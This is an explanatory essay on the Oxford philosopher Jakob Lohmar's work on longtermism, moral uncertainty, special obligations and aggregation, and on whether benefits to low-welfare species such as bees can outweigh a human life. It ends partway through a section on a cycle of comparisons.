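# Jakob Lohmar on longtermism, population ethics and prioritising existential risk

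## Jakob Lohmar's work and the ideas behind it

Jakob Lohmar is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are particularly important morally. Lohmar's doctoral project is about whether the morally best acts open to us now are the ones with the best effects on the far future. In separate work on animals, Lohmar considers whether enough small benefits to creatures such as bees or salmon could ever outweigh saving a human life.

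Before Oxford, Lohmar studied philosophy and some economics in Germany, and for a couple of years helped to run the Bonn group of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Lohmar also worked in Germany as a research assistant for a few semesters and taught seminars on moral uncertainty and on the epistemology of disagreement (roughly, how far you should revise a belief when a well-informed person rejects it). On the Effective Altruism Forum, Lohmar describes a dissertation in progress "with a focus on non-consequentialist considerations and moral uncertainty", and a plan to stay in the field after the doctorate. In the most recent article, Lohmar gives St Anne's College as an affiliation and thanks two funders: EA Funds, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation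 close to the Green party, which provided a scholarship.

The writings are few. In order:

- Lohmar, in *Longtermism about the Moral Goodness of Acts* (2022), summarises the dissertation in one paragraph for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's website.
- Lohmar (2024), in *The Moral Importance of Low Welfare Species*, asks whether benefits to animals with a small capacity for wellbeing can outweigh a human life. The essay won the graduate category of the National Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics.
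- Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, expands that essay into an article for the *Journal of Practical Ethics* and proposes a principle that the essay had only sketched.
- Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum range over several topics. Some of them respond to *Doing Prioritization Better*, a post about how the movement compares causes.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which worked on questions of this kind, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its publication list includes outside authors as well as staff, but has no paper by Lohmar. Acknowledgements show a looser connection. Wilkinson (2023) thanks Lohmar and four others for comments in *How to neglect the long term*, a working paper of the institute, and Lohmar's own article includes thanks to Andreas Mogensen, who worked there.

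### The basic ideas

Longtermism has weaker and stronger versions. Lohmar's summary starts from the weaker version, that far-future effects are particularly important. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney discuss a stronger one, that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Wilkinson limits the claim to some of the most important decisions people now face.

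The motive is largely the number of people who could live in the future. About 8 billion people are alive now, and Wilkinson reckons that if we do not wipe ourselves out too soon, our descendants may well outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1. Someone with a modest sum to donate could relieve poverty this year or support a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. The first gift would almost certainly help somebody, while Wilkinson suggests that the second plausibly has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less of preventing a nuclear war.

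Longtermists usually compare such gifts by expected value, multiplying the size of each possible benefit by its probability and adding the results. If one gift is sure to help ten people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of helping a hundred million people just as much, the first helps ten people in expectation and the second helps a hundred. None of this implies that the future should get everything. Even the "strong longtermism" of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, as Lohmar points out in a forum comment, concerns what to do at the margin, and does not require us to spend even half of our resources on the long term.

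An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed most people alive would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt over a few centuries. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if nobody died in setting it up. Lohmar's examples of existential threats are nuclear war and extreme climate change. Longtermism is distinct from concern about extinction, though people sometimes conflate them. Wilkinson observes that if vast numbers of people will live whatever we do, the stakes are already enormous, because we may be able to make those lives better or worse.

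The reasons discussed so far have been consequentialist, meaning that they come from the value of what an act brings about. The philosopher Toby Ord describes consequentialism as the tradition that focuses on producing the best outcome, and contrasts it with deontology, which treats ethics as a system of rules governing right action. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and on Friday you learn that a stranger across town would get slightly more out of your help. The extra benefit is a consequentialist reason to help the stranger. Your promise is a non-consequentialist reason to help your friend, even though your friend would gain less. Special obligations to family also give non-consequentialist reasons, and perhaps so do the obligations to present people and the next generation that Lohmar considers in the dissertation. Most non-consequentialists accept that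 outcomes give us reasons, but think we have other reasons too.

Someone who can't tell who is right about this faces moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral reasons exist and how strong they are. It differs from uncertainty about the facts. A person who knew every fact would know whether a donation will lower the risk of war, but might still be unsure whether a promise to a friend outweighs a larger benefit to a stranger.

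A standard illustration is a diner who is 80% confident that eating meat is harmless and 20% confident that it is seriously wrong. If the first view is correct, ordering the steak is better by 1 unit, because the diner likes steak. If the second is correct, it is worse by 10. Weighting each verdict by its probability gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the diner should skip the steak despite thinking it probably harmless. On a rival approach, the diner should act on whichever view seems likeliest, and so order it. The weighted sum also requires a common scale for comparing the "1" of one theory with the "10" of another, and it is far from obvious that such a scale exists. In his summary, Lohmar asks what is morally best in light of our moral uncertainty, without committing to a method.

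Population ethics deals with acts that affect who will ever exist, or how many. Thornley defines it in much this way in a 2023 Oxford thesis listed on PhilPeople. In a forum comment, Lohmar gives a test case in which some resources can either double the happiness of an already happy person or create a new person as happy as the first is now. If the first person's happiness starts at 10, the choice is between one life at 20 and two lives at 10 each. On a view that adds up wellbeing, the two outcomes are equally good. The single life at 20 is better on a view that averages wellbeing, and also on a view that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone who exists either way.

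Lohmar grants that common sense leans towards making people happy rather than making happy people, but has the opposite intuition when imagining the new person alive and grateful, and thinks creating that person was the right decision. The thought experiment is only modest evidence, because it focuses on the new person. Imagining the original person instead, who could have been twice as happy, may well reverse the intuition. Lohmar would probably not be surprised, having said in the same comment that intuitions here are fragile and depend a lot on the framing.

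The subject matters even to those who have no interest in making the population larger. Wilkinson argues that any action that changes life for vast numbers of future people will also change the circumstances in which people conceive children, so that different children are born. A policy that makes the year 2400 go better will mostly lead to different, better-off people existing, rather than improve the lives of particular people. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and some critics of longtermism use it to question in what sense we have done any good if no individual is better off. Lohmar notes in the 2025 article that the same problem arises for farmed animals, because better living conditions on a large scale would probably replace worse-off animals with different, better-off ones. Lohmar warns against making too much of the problem, since policies that mitigate climate change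 also alter which humans come to exist.

Partial aggregation is a view about adding up benefits to different people. Some philosophers, including Alastair Norcross and Joe Horton, think that curing enough mild headaches would outweigh saving one person's life. At the other extreme, John Taurek held that the number of people helped generally doesn't matter. Lohmar finds Taurek's view highly implausible because it implies that if you should save a life rather than prevent one case of constant paralysis, you should also save the life rather than prevent a billion cases.

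Partial aggregation is an intermediate view on which many smaller benefits can outweigh a larger one, but only if each is big enough to be relevant to it. For example, preventing enough cases of paralysis would outweigh saving a life, but preventing any number of headaches would not. The view is awkward for longtermists, whose case depends on adding up benefits over a huge population. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about whether such sums determine what we should do.

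### Best outcome, morally best act, required act

Much of the disagreement about longtermism is hard to follow because people use the same words to answer different questions. Suppose Ana has £3,000 to spare. Giving it to a malaria charity would do the most good, but her brother, who supported her through university, is behind with his rent, and she would also like a holiday.

The best outcome is, by assumption, the one in which the charity gets the money. Which act is morally best depends on all of Ana's moral reasons. If her obligation to her brother is strong enough, it could be morally best for her to pay his rent even though giving to the charity would do more good. Perhaps none of these acts is required. Many people think that Ana may take the holiday without doing anything wrong, because morality leaves her some room to pursue her own projects (philosophers call this a personal prerogative).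 But if she had promised her brother the money, paying his rent might be her duty.

Philosophers call questions about the value of outcomes axiological, and questions about what we ought to do deontic. Wilkinson's longtermism is axiological because it ranks outcomes and risky prospects without stating that we ought to do what is best for the long-term future. Wilkinson also speaks of which options are "morally best", but Lohmar uses nearly the same phrase for something else. Lohmar's dissertation summary leaves open whether the act that brings about the most good is morally best overall, since non-consequentialist reasons may favour a different act. Lohmar's thesis is therefore about the second of Ana's questions. It could be true even if we have no duty to help the far future, and establishing it takes more than showing that the best outcomes lie there.

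Greaves and MacAskill try to move from claims about which outcomes are best to claims about what we ought to do, using what they call the stakes-sensitivity principle. According to this principle, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint (such as a ban on killing) stands in the way, and our own projects would suffer comparatively little. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, sets out how this argument is supposed to lead from axiological to deontic longtermism. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the principle, arguing that our duty to help others is inherently limited, so that we must help often enough but may otherwise choose whom to help and how.

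*In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to Unruh with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning, and your finger already rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. The post's author thinks it would hardly be decent to refuse to press it because the rescue does nothing for music, the cause you favour. The author adds that the word "duty" matters little anyway, because good people want to know what is most worth choosing when all reasons are properly weighed, not just the least they can get away with.

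Lohmar could not "agree more" on that point. Lohmar complained under the post that moral philosophers separate the axiological from the deontic, read "deontic" narrowly as obligation, and so overlook the more interesting questions in between. This habit encourages the bad inference that, because we are not consequentialists, good outcomes do not oblige us and so we needn't bother about them.

Lohmar nevertheless thought there was a good objection to the principle, which he credited to Mogensen. Perhaps benefits add up without limit when we rank outcomes, but not when we ask how strong our reasons are. Curing a billion headaches could then be a better outcome than saving one life and still give us less reason to act. Similarly, an act might have extremely good consequences for the far future, but these might give us too weak a reason to outweigh a constraint.

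The author answered that reasons for action should follow what we ought to prefer, all things considered, and that unlimited adding up seems right for preferences too. Lohmar replied that some morally relevant features of an act may not affect how preferable its outcome is, and that someone could, without confusion, prefer one outcome and think they ought to bring about another, though this would be a "weird view to have". The author objected that you would then be obliged to do something while hoping to fail. Lohmar called that a strange combination and promised to think more about it.

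If Lohmar's point holds, it threatens non-consequentialism less than it may seem to. Promises and special obligations survive, because Ana can prefer, all things considered, that she keep her promise to her brother. The point is a bigger problem for Mogensen's objection, whose defenders must either accept the strange combination or say that we shouldn't prefer the billion cured headaches. Lohmar suspected that non-consequentialists would say the latter, but did not find it very intuitive.

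## Whether helping the far future is morally best

No thesis or paper from Lohmar's doctoral project appears to be public, so the one-paragraph summary of 2022 is the only guide to how the argument runs. Lohmar's case for the longtermist thesis goes roughly like this:

1. A huge number of people could live in the far future.
2. We can affect how well off they can expect to be, and whether they exist at all.
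3. So we can do much more good in expectation by aiming at the far future. Reducing existential risk, for example, could have more expected value than anything we could do for people now.
4. The morally best acts are those that do the most good in expectation.
5. So the morally best acts are those with the best effects on the far future.

The summary leaves step 4 unstated, but the argument needs something like it, and it is the step that Lohmar goes on to question.

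Suppose a foundation can afford one of two grants. Option A would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100 million. Option B would save 100 people now. Suppose also that a trillion people will live in the future if we avoid extinction. Option A then secures 10,000 future lives in expectation. If every life counts equally, Option A is 100 times better than Option B.

### How much good the far future offers

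Step 2 is open to doubt because the effects of most of our actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, answer with the image of a golf ball blown around a green. The ball keeps moving on the grass but stays put once it drops into a hole. Extinction is like the hole, so if we can make it less likely, the effect lasts.

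A trillion future people is a modest figure in this literature. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, work with three estimates of the expected number: 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest assumes that nobody ever settles space and that there are never any conscious digital beings. The highest depends on small chances of enormous futures, since even 0.01% confidence that humanity will fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total. As a benchmark for helping people now they take malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. Their results for each $100 spent, in expected lives, are:

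| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only spending to reduce AI risk does more good than spending on bed nets, and the AI figure is the least well supported of the four. Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of that risk.

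The asteroid figure is also shaky. It implies a cost of over $3 million per life on the lowest estimate, but Greaves and colleagues get $400 with the same number of future people. The two pieces differ by a factor of about 8,000, though they came out in the same year and share two authors. Greaves and colleagues use an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. The working paper treats big impacts as much rarer, gives each only a 1% chance of causing extinction, and assumes that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth.

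The example simply assumes that the foundation's two grants cost the same. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, A would cost about $1 million, enough for nets to save 250 people. On their pandemic figures, which they consider very conservative, A would cost more than $5 billion. If nets remained as effective at that scale, the same money would save over a million people, far more than A's 10,000.

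If the far future does offer much larger benefits, then doing the most good is nearly the same as doing what is best for the far future. Suppose the best available far-future benefit is 1,000, at no cost to people now, and the best near-term benefit is 10. Any option within 10% of the best overall must be worth at least 900. At most 10 of that can come from the near term, so the option must deliver at least 890 of the possible 1,000 to the far future. Greaves and MacAskill prove a general version of this result. It takes Lohmar's argument from step 4 to the conclusion, or close enough, given that the summary states the thesis only roughly.

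### Special obligations to people alive now

Lohmar objects that we may have special obligations to present people and the next generation because of our personal relations to them. If so, it might be morally best to work on extreme poverty even if we could do more good by targeting the far future.

This favours B only if each of the 100 people counts more than 100 times as much as a future person. With a weight of 50, B is worth 5,000, which is less than A's 10,000, but with a weight of 200 it is worth 20,000.

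A weight above 100 is easy to accept in some cases. Many parents would save their own child before a hundred strangers, and few of us would blame them. But the foundation has probably never met the people B would save, and may have little in common with them beyond being alive at the same time. Greaves and colleagues think it clear that we should spare two people from torture a hundred years from now rather than one person ten years from now. If the one person is alive today and counts for more than 100 future people, we should spare that person rather than even a hundred future people. I expect most people to balk at this. Personal relations seem a better reason to favour family and friends than to favour the distant poor, although extreme poverty is Lohmar's own example.

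The required weight also rises with the size of the future. With 100 trillion future people it is 10,000, and with 10²⁴ it is 100 trillion. If special obligations act as a fixed multiplier, a large enough future will outweigh them. But this assumes that benefits keep strengthening our reasons without limit, which is false if the objection Lohmar credits to Mogensen is right.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

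The foundation may not know whether present people have any special claim. Suppose it is considering two views. On the impartial view everyone counts as 1, so A is worth 10,000 and B is worth 100. On the partial view future people still count as 1 but present people count as 1,000, so B is worth 100,000. If the foundation has credence *p* in the partial view and maximises expected moral value, it should value B at

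100,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*)

and A at 10,000 either way. B wins once *p* exceeds 9,900/99,900, or about 10%. The foundation could be 85% confident in the impartial view and should still save the hundred people.

Lohmar's summary doesn't give a method for handling moral uncertainty, so none of this arithmetic is Lohmar's. The arithmetic assumes that there are only two views to consider and that we should maximise expected value across them. Above all, it assumes that we can compare the strength of reasons across theories.

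The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The partial view fixes only a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between present and future people. We could equally count present people at 1 and future people at 0.001, and the view would still rank the options the same way in every choice. But A would then be worth only 10 on the partial view, while B would be worth 100 on both views, so B would be the better option only if *p* exceeded about 99%.

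One reason to prefer the original scale is that special obligations usually add to the reasons we have to help anyone, so accepting them shouldn't make future people matter less. The other scale suits someone who thinks distant people matter less in themselves. A person who doubts that such comparisons make sense can't rely on either number. If the foundation simply acted on whichever view it found more likely, the threshold would be 50%.

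Maximising expected moral value also gives extreme views a lot of influence. If the partial view counted present people a million times over, a credence of 0.01% in it would be enough to favour B. This influence can also favour longtermism. With 10²⁴ future people, A is worth 10¹⁶ and has a higher expected value than B even if the foundation is certain that present people count 1,000 times over.

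### Whether preventing good lives is a loss

A's 10,000 lives belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Their absence is a loss only if adding good lives to the world has value. Lohmar's case relies on this premise, because one of its reasons for targeting the far future is that we can affect people's "very existence".

Those who hold a person-affecting view deny the premise, because they think we have reason to make people's lives good but not to create more good lives. Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction would not be so bad on such a view, and might even be good. People who give extra weight to bad lives, or who expect future lives to be bad overall, may reach a similar conclusion.

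On a person-affecting view, B may beat A only narrowly, because a catastrophe would also kill the people alive at the time. If the danger lies within the lifetimes of the 8 billion people alive now, cutting the risk by 1 in 100 million saves 80 of them in expectation, compared with 100 for B. If A cut the risk by 1 in 70 million instead, it would save more people than B, even with no future lives counted.

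Those 80 lives also change the earlier results, because special obligations to present people now count in favour of both grants. If each present person has weight *w*, A is worth 80*w* + 10,000 and B is worth 100*w*, so B is better only if *w* is above 500, up from 100. The moral-uncertainty calculation now favours B only if the foundation's credence in the partial view is above about 50%, up from 10%.

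Including the next generation, as Lohmar does, could further strengthen the case for A. Greaves and colleagues expect more than ten billion births this century, and A would secure about 100 of them in expectation if the danger came before they were born. But an obligation to the next generation is more naturally understood as an obligation to treat its members well if they exist than to create them. None of this supports a grant against a danger several centuries away, when everyone now alive will be dead.

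Greaves and colleagues reply differently to the person-affecting view. They argue that we can influence other lasting states besides extinction. We might affect which values guide powerful AI systems, or how much permanent damage climate change does. A grant for this kind of work would improve the lives of the trillion future people rather than ensure that they exist.

The non-identity problem complicates this reply, since a large change to the future also changes who is born. On a strict person-affecting view, replacing a trillion people with a trillion happier ones is better for nobody. Fewer people hold the strict view, though. Many who see no value in adding lives can accept the reply because, as Mogensen points out, they still accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that if two possible populations are the same size, the one with higher average wellbeing is better.

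In a footnote on non-identity in farmed animals, Lohmar grants that changing who exists could make a moral difference, but warns against overstating that difference. This warning lends some support to improving the lives of future people, but the footnote doesn't address whether adding people has value, which A depends on.

### From high stakes to obligation

Greaves and colleagues think that if A would do far more good than B, the foundation must choose A. They compare two cases at a shallow pond. You need not wade in to fetch a child's football, even if the child's joy would outweigh the damage to your clothes. But if the child is drowning, you must wade in, because much more is at stake and you would still sacrifice little. They think long-term projects are closer to the drowning case.

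Mogensen doubts that high stakes generally have this effect, and uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks, and we can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to rescue him no matter how many people are watching. But if the viewers' enjoyment adds up, a big enough audience would make leaving him there the better outcome, by as large a margin as we like.

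Mogensen argues that if enough people are watching, rescuing Jones is not the better outcome. It would be better to relieve many people of a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to relieve Jones, better still to relieve even more people of a slightly milder pain, and so on down to the annoyance of missing some football. If each outcome is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

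Judgements about what we *ought* to do don't chain in this way. You ought to divert a train from five people towards one, killing that person, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push the one in front of the train to save them, even if that person would survive with a life barely worth living. If these judgements chained, you ought to divert the train and kill the person rather than push them, even though pushing is better for that person and worse for nobody.

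Mogensen thinks the bigger obstacle for longtermists is the non-identity problem. Hiroko has an infection that will clear within a year. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes for the example that blindness lowers wellbeing, and accepts that it would be better to wait. But Hiroko may permissibly have a blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than a sighted one. Mogensen asks why, then, she may not have the blind child rather than the sighted one. He offers this to shift the burden of proof, and admits that it doesn't settle the question. High stakes wouldn't obviously change the verdict, because if Hiroko may make this choice once, she may presumably make it repeatedly, and the difference in value can then grow without limit.

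Mogensen explains the verdict by distinguishing a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require it. The goodness of an extra life might justify having a child despite some burden on others, without obliging a couple to have one. If that is correct, the foundation may choose A, but the future lives don't give it a duty to do so.

This may not refute Lohmar's thesis, which is about what is morally best and does not imply a duty. Mogensen even allows that Hiroko has more moral reason to wait. The choice between A and B is harder, because the reason to save the hundred people may require saving them as well as justify it. If reasons have both requiring and justifying strength, it isn't obvious which should determine what is morally best.

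### Tiny chances for a great many people

Curran's objection is a greater threat to the thesis because, if it succeeds, A may be impermissible, and an impermissible act can hardly be the morally best one. In Curran's main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, or halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The second option saves 50 people in expectation.

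Curran first looks at how each option changes each person's prospects. Each patient goes from near-certain death to near-certain survival, while each of the 100 million gains one chance in two million. Curran tests whether a claim that small can count against a patient's by asking whether you could refuse to take the same risk yourself to save the patient. If a child is choking across the road, you must cross to help despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car. So the tiny risks don't count, and no number of them can outweigh the patients' claims. A gives each future person an even smaller chance, 1 in 100 million.

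Mogensen objects that this style of reasoning seems to imply that we should treat one dying person rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Mogensen thinks nobody should take that view seriously. Curran can avoid this result by considering instead the claims of whoever would turn out to be harmed. If Arthur's 100 million people faced separate risks, as people often do in vaccination cases, about 100 would die without his help and about 50 with it, and each of the 50 he could save would have as strong a claim as a patient.

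A catastrophe, however, is all or nothing. If Arthur funds the AI research, he will almost certainly save nobody, so he can't tell the patients that he let them die to save fifty others. Curran therefore discounts each potential victim's claim according to the tiny difference Arthur makes to the probability, which leaves the claim too weak to count. If we instead decided which claims count before discounting them, which might seem fairer, we could never open a convenient flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because the passengers' convenience would not count against even the remotest risk of death from a falling plane.

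Two policies that save the same expected number of lives can therefore fall on opposite sides of the line, depending on whether people's risks are linked. Curran finds this less strange than it sounds, because what we can justify to others depends on what we can reasonably expect to happen. The same reasoning would probably also rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters, which is a harder problem. Curran admits that some readers will see this as a reason to drop the limits on adding up claims, and suspects that no moral theory can accommodate both those limits and our concern about catastrophes.

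The verdict may also depend on how we group our acts. Five million grants like A would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points if their effects add up, and a one-in-twenty chance of preventing extinction is not obviously too small to count. The summary lists aggregation as a keyword but does not discuss it. Lohmar's later principle about which benefits are relevant to a human life compares the size of benefits but not their probability.

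Wilkinson argues that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds, whatever the facts about what we can achieve, has severe theoretical drawbacks, and that critics would do better to dispute the facts. Since Wilkinson's longtermism is a claim about ranking outcomes and prospects, defenders of special obligations can accept this argument, agree that A offers the better prospect, and still think it morally best to save the hundred people. Disputing the facts also looks promising, because the asteroid estimates differ so widely. Curran also cites work by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that reducing existential risk has a far lower expected value than longtermists tend to think.

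## Whether many small benefits can outweigh a human life

Curran's objection depends on the idea that some claims are too weak to count against a life, however many people have them. In a 2025 journal article, Lohmar considers where that threshold lies when the small benefits go to animals such as bees and salmon. Lohmar assumes that the person we could save instead would go on to live a long, good life.

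The animals in question belong to what Lohmar calls low-welfare species. An individual's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst lifetime wellbeing it could realistically have. The possibility of a machine that keeps a mouse blissful for centuries doesn't widen the mouse's range, because no such machine exists. A species is low-welfare if its range is several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. Half the human range is far too large to qualify, but anything under 0.1% is small enough. Invertebrates probably qualify if they have any wellbeing at all, and many fish, birds, reptiles and small mammals may too. Their small ranges would be explained by their often short lives, possibly less intense feelings, and inability to enjoy goods such as scientific understanding.

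In his 2024 prize essay, Lohmar instead called a benefit "minor" if no number of such benefits could outweigh a human life, and a species low-welfare if its whole welfare range was the size of a minor benefit. That definition depends on a disputed moral view, because if preventing enough headaches can outweigh saving a life, there may be no minor benefits and hence no low-welfare species. The newer definition refers only to size, so someone can agree that bees are a low-welfare species without deciding whether many small benefits can outweigh a life.

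The question matters for donors choosing between, for example, protecting people in extreme poverty from tropical diseases and campaigning against the inhumane treatment of farmed salmon. The same money can probably reach far more fish than people. If benefits to fish can outweigh a human life in principle, they may sometimes do so in practice, although Lohmar stresses that this is far from certain. He admits that the conclusion would be hard to accept, but we have a selfish interest in rejecting it, and nobody can really picture how many small animals there are.

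### Why tiny benefits might not count

The most anyone can do for an animal is to raise it from the bottom of its welfare range to the top. For a low-welfare animal such as a bee, even that benefit is tiny compared with saving a human life. The argument for always putting the human first adds a premise Lohmar calls "Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits": no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a vastly larger benefit to someone else. If that is right, benefits to any number of bees cannot outweigh saving one human life.

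Its main support comes from the choice between saving one life and curing many mild headaches. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports a 2015 survey in which 64% of 532 respondents thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a life but that curing headaches never could. Only about 5% thought that curing enough headaches could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the wider public, but it suggests that more than a few authors share the intuition.

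The natural explanation is that headaches are too small compared with a life, whereas paraplegia is not. On this "absolute" test, a benefit is relevant to a larger one if and only if it is large enough compared with it. Some philosophers also give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Lohmar doubts that this extra weight should make tiny benefits relevant, since enough headaches could then outweigh a life if the sufferers were badly off enough.

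### Creatures with far larger welfare ranges

Lohmar tests the premise by putting us in the bees' position. He imagines a species whose members live so long, or feel so intensely, that the whole range of human welfare is tiny beside theirs. With the same resources, we can either give one of these creatures a benefit a million times larger than the largest human benefit, or give the largest human benefit to a billion people. Helping the people does a thousand times more good in total. But each person's benefit is tiny by comparison, so the premise implies that we should help the one creature, however many people we could help instead. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong.

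The case resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gets more wellbeing from each resource than all of us together. Many people think we shouldn't give the monster everything, but that intuition is open to doubt, because doing so would produce the most wellbeing. Lohmar avoids this problem by choosing numbers that make the human total larger. With these numbers, someone could still think that the creature should come before a single human, or even before a million. The essay used the same imaginary species but didn't include the figures or the comparison with Nozick.

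Self-interest is also less likely to distort our judgement here, because as far as we know no such creatures exist. Lohmar mentions in a footnote that sentient artificial intelligences might one day have such ranges, as the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have suggested. He adds that few people believe this and that it probably doesn't affect our intuitions. If such systems did exist, anyone who accepted the premise would have to save one of them rather than any number of people.

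A defender of human priority needs some other difference between our position and the bees'. They could propose a fixed threshold, with the largest human benefits above it and every benefit to a bee below. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient. Members of the high-welfare species would presumably set the threshold above any benefit we could receive, and we have no good reason to trust our choice of threshold over theirs.

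Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, give a less arbitrary reason for a threshold. They base it on what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, knowledge and play, so losing a leg falls above the threshold and having liver spots falls below it. But their account covers what people need *as human beings*, and was designed for conflicts between people. It gives no reason to put a bee's life below the threshold, since a bee needs its life for everything bees do.

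The other way to resist the argument is to hold that some human goods are better than any amount of the goods available to bees. The two cases would then differ, because the benefit to the imaginary creature is only finitely larger than ours. Lohmar replies that such views have very implausible implications for human wellbeing. There might also be goods for the high-welfare species that no amount of ours could match. Few of us would then be willing to give that species absolute priority.

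### Fairness and empathy

Lohmar offers two positive arguments that bees can sometimes come first, since rebutting an argument for human priority doesn't establish this. The argument from fairness starts from the claim that if we could do an enormous amount of good for a species, in ways that mattered to each animal, it would be unfair never to do any of it. Strict priority for human lives would have this result, because we could almost always save a human life through a charity instead. Under strict priority, we arguably shouldn't even spend a minute helping a bee out of a room, since enough saved minutes would add up to something useful for people.

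Lohmar compares this with medical priorities. People disagree about whether it is unfair to save a healthy person rather than a disabled person whose life would contain less wellbeing. It is obviously unfair to save one healthy person no matter how many disabled people we could save instead. But people with headaches cannot complain of discrimination when we save a life instead of treating their headaches.

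The essay claimed that fairness requires giving considerable weight to animals with a low capacity for wellbeing, whereas the article needs only the weaker claim that we should sometimes help them. Crisp goes further than either in *Invertebrate Ethics*, where he argues that justice favours priority for most invertebrates because their lives are worth so much less to them. But even the weaker claim assumes that we owe bees fairness. Someone who thinks we owe fairness only to other people can condemn discrimination against disabled people and still put any human life before any number of bees.

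According to the argument from empathy, which doesn't compare species, a bee's life is all the bee has, even if it looks insignificant to us. Lohmar thinks a creature with a bee's prospects would be right to see its life this way, although he doesn't claim that bees reflect on it. He also thinks it would be arrogant to treat a bee's greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

Voorhoeve's account of relevance can be extended to support this, though he discusses only people. If you can use your own resources either to prevent yourself from becoming paraplegic or to save a stranger's life, you may put yourself first, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve concludes that a claim counts against a life only if we could sympathise with the claimant's wish to put that claim first. If we imagine a bee making such a choice, it seems hard to blame it for preferring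 its own life to a human stranger's. Lohmar hints at a connection in the essay when he notes that a theory of this kind might give similar results if it assigned claims to all animals.

### The combined test

Both arguments support measuring a benefit against the range of wellbeing possible for its recipient. On this "relative" test, saving a bee's life is a very large benefit because it accounts for much of the wellbeing a bee can have. The relevant range is the individual's, so if a chronic illness severely limits how much wellbeing someone can have, we shouldn't dismiss a benefit to them because it would be small for most humans. Lohmar leaves open whether to use a person's actual wellbeing instead of their range.

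The essay used only the relative test, but in the article Lohmar finds that this test fails on its own. Suppose that curing a human headache and saving a bee's life are benefits of the same absolute size. The headache is trivial relative to a human range, so the relative test implies that we should save one bee rather than cure any number of headaches. But surely it would be better to spare the whole human population a headache than to save one bee.

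Lohmar therefore proposes, tentatively, that a benefit is relevant to another if *either* its absolute size or its relative size is large enough in comparison. Some invented numbers make this easier to follow:

- A human has a range of 100,000, and saving a human life is worth 50,000.
- A bee has a range of 10, and saving its life is worth 5.
- Curing a human headache is also worth 5.

Saving either life is then worth half the recipient's range, while curing the headache is worth 0.005% of it. The table shows whether enough instances of the first benefit could outweigh one of the second.

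| Comparison | Absolute test | Relative test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches against a human life | No | No | No |
| Headaches against a bee's life | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bees' lives against a human life | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human lives against a high-welfare life | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the combined test matches Lohmar's judgement in every row. This match is weaker support than it looks, because he built the test to fit these cases and grants that it is less simple than the other two. Voorhoeve's idea might supply the rationale the test lacks. You may cure your own headache instead of saving a bee, but not instead of saving a person. It is probably also permissible to save your own life rather than that of a creature with far more to lose. If the bee may also put itself first, asking only whether self-concern is permissible gives the same four answers.

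It is harder to accept that two equal benefits can have different standing. A gain of 5 counts against a human life if it goes to a bee, but not if it goes to a person with a headache. A critic may ask why a benefit should matter more because its recipient could never have had much. Lohmar accepts the same result among humans. Relieving headaches would count against a life if the sufferers had disabilities so extreme that relief was a significant share of all the wellbeing they could ever have. Anyone who rejects this result should probably reject the relative test too.

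### A cycle of bees, headaches and lives

The combined test also seems to permit a cycle, which Lohmar does not discuss. Suppose that relevant benefits add up according to their size, and that you can do only one of the following:

- save one human life, worth 50,000
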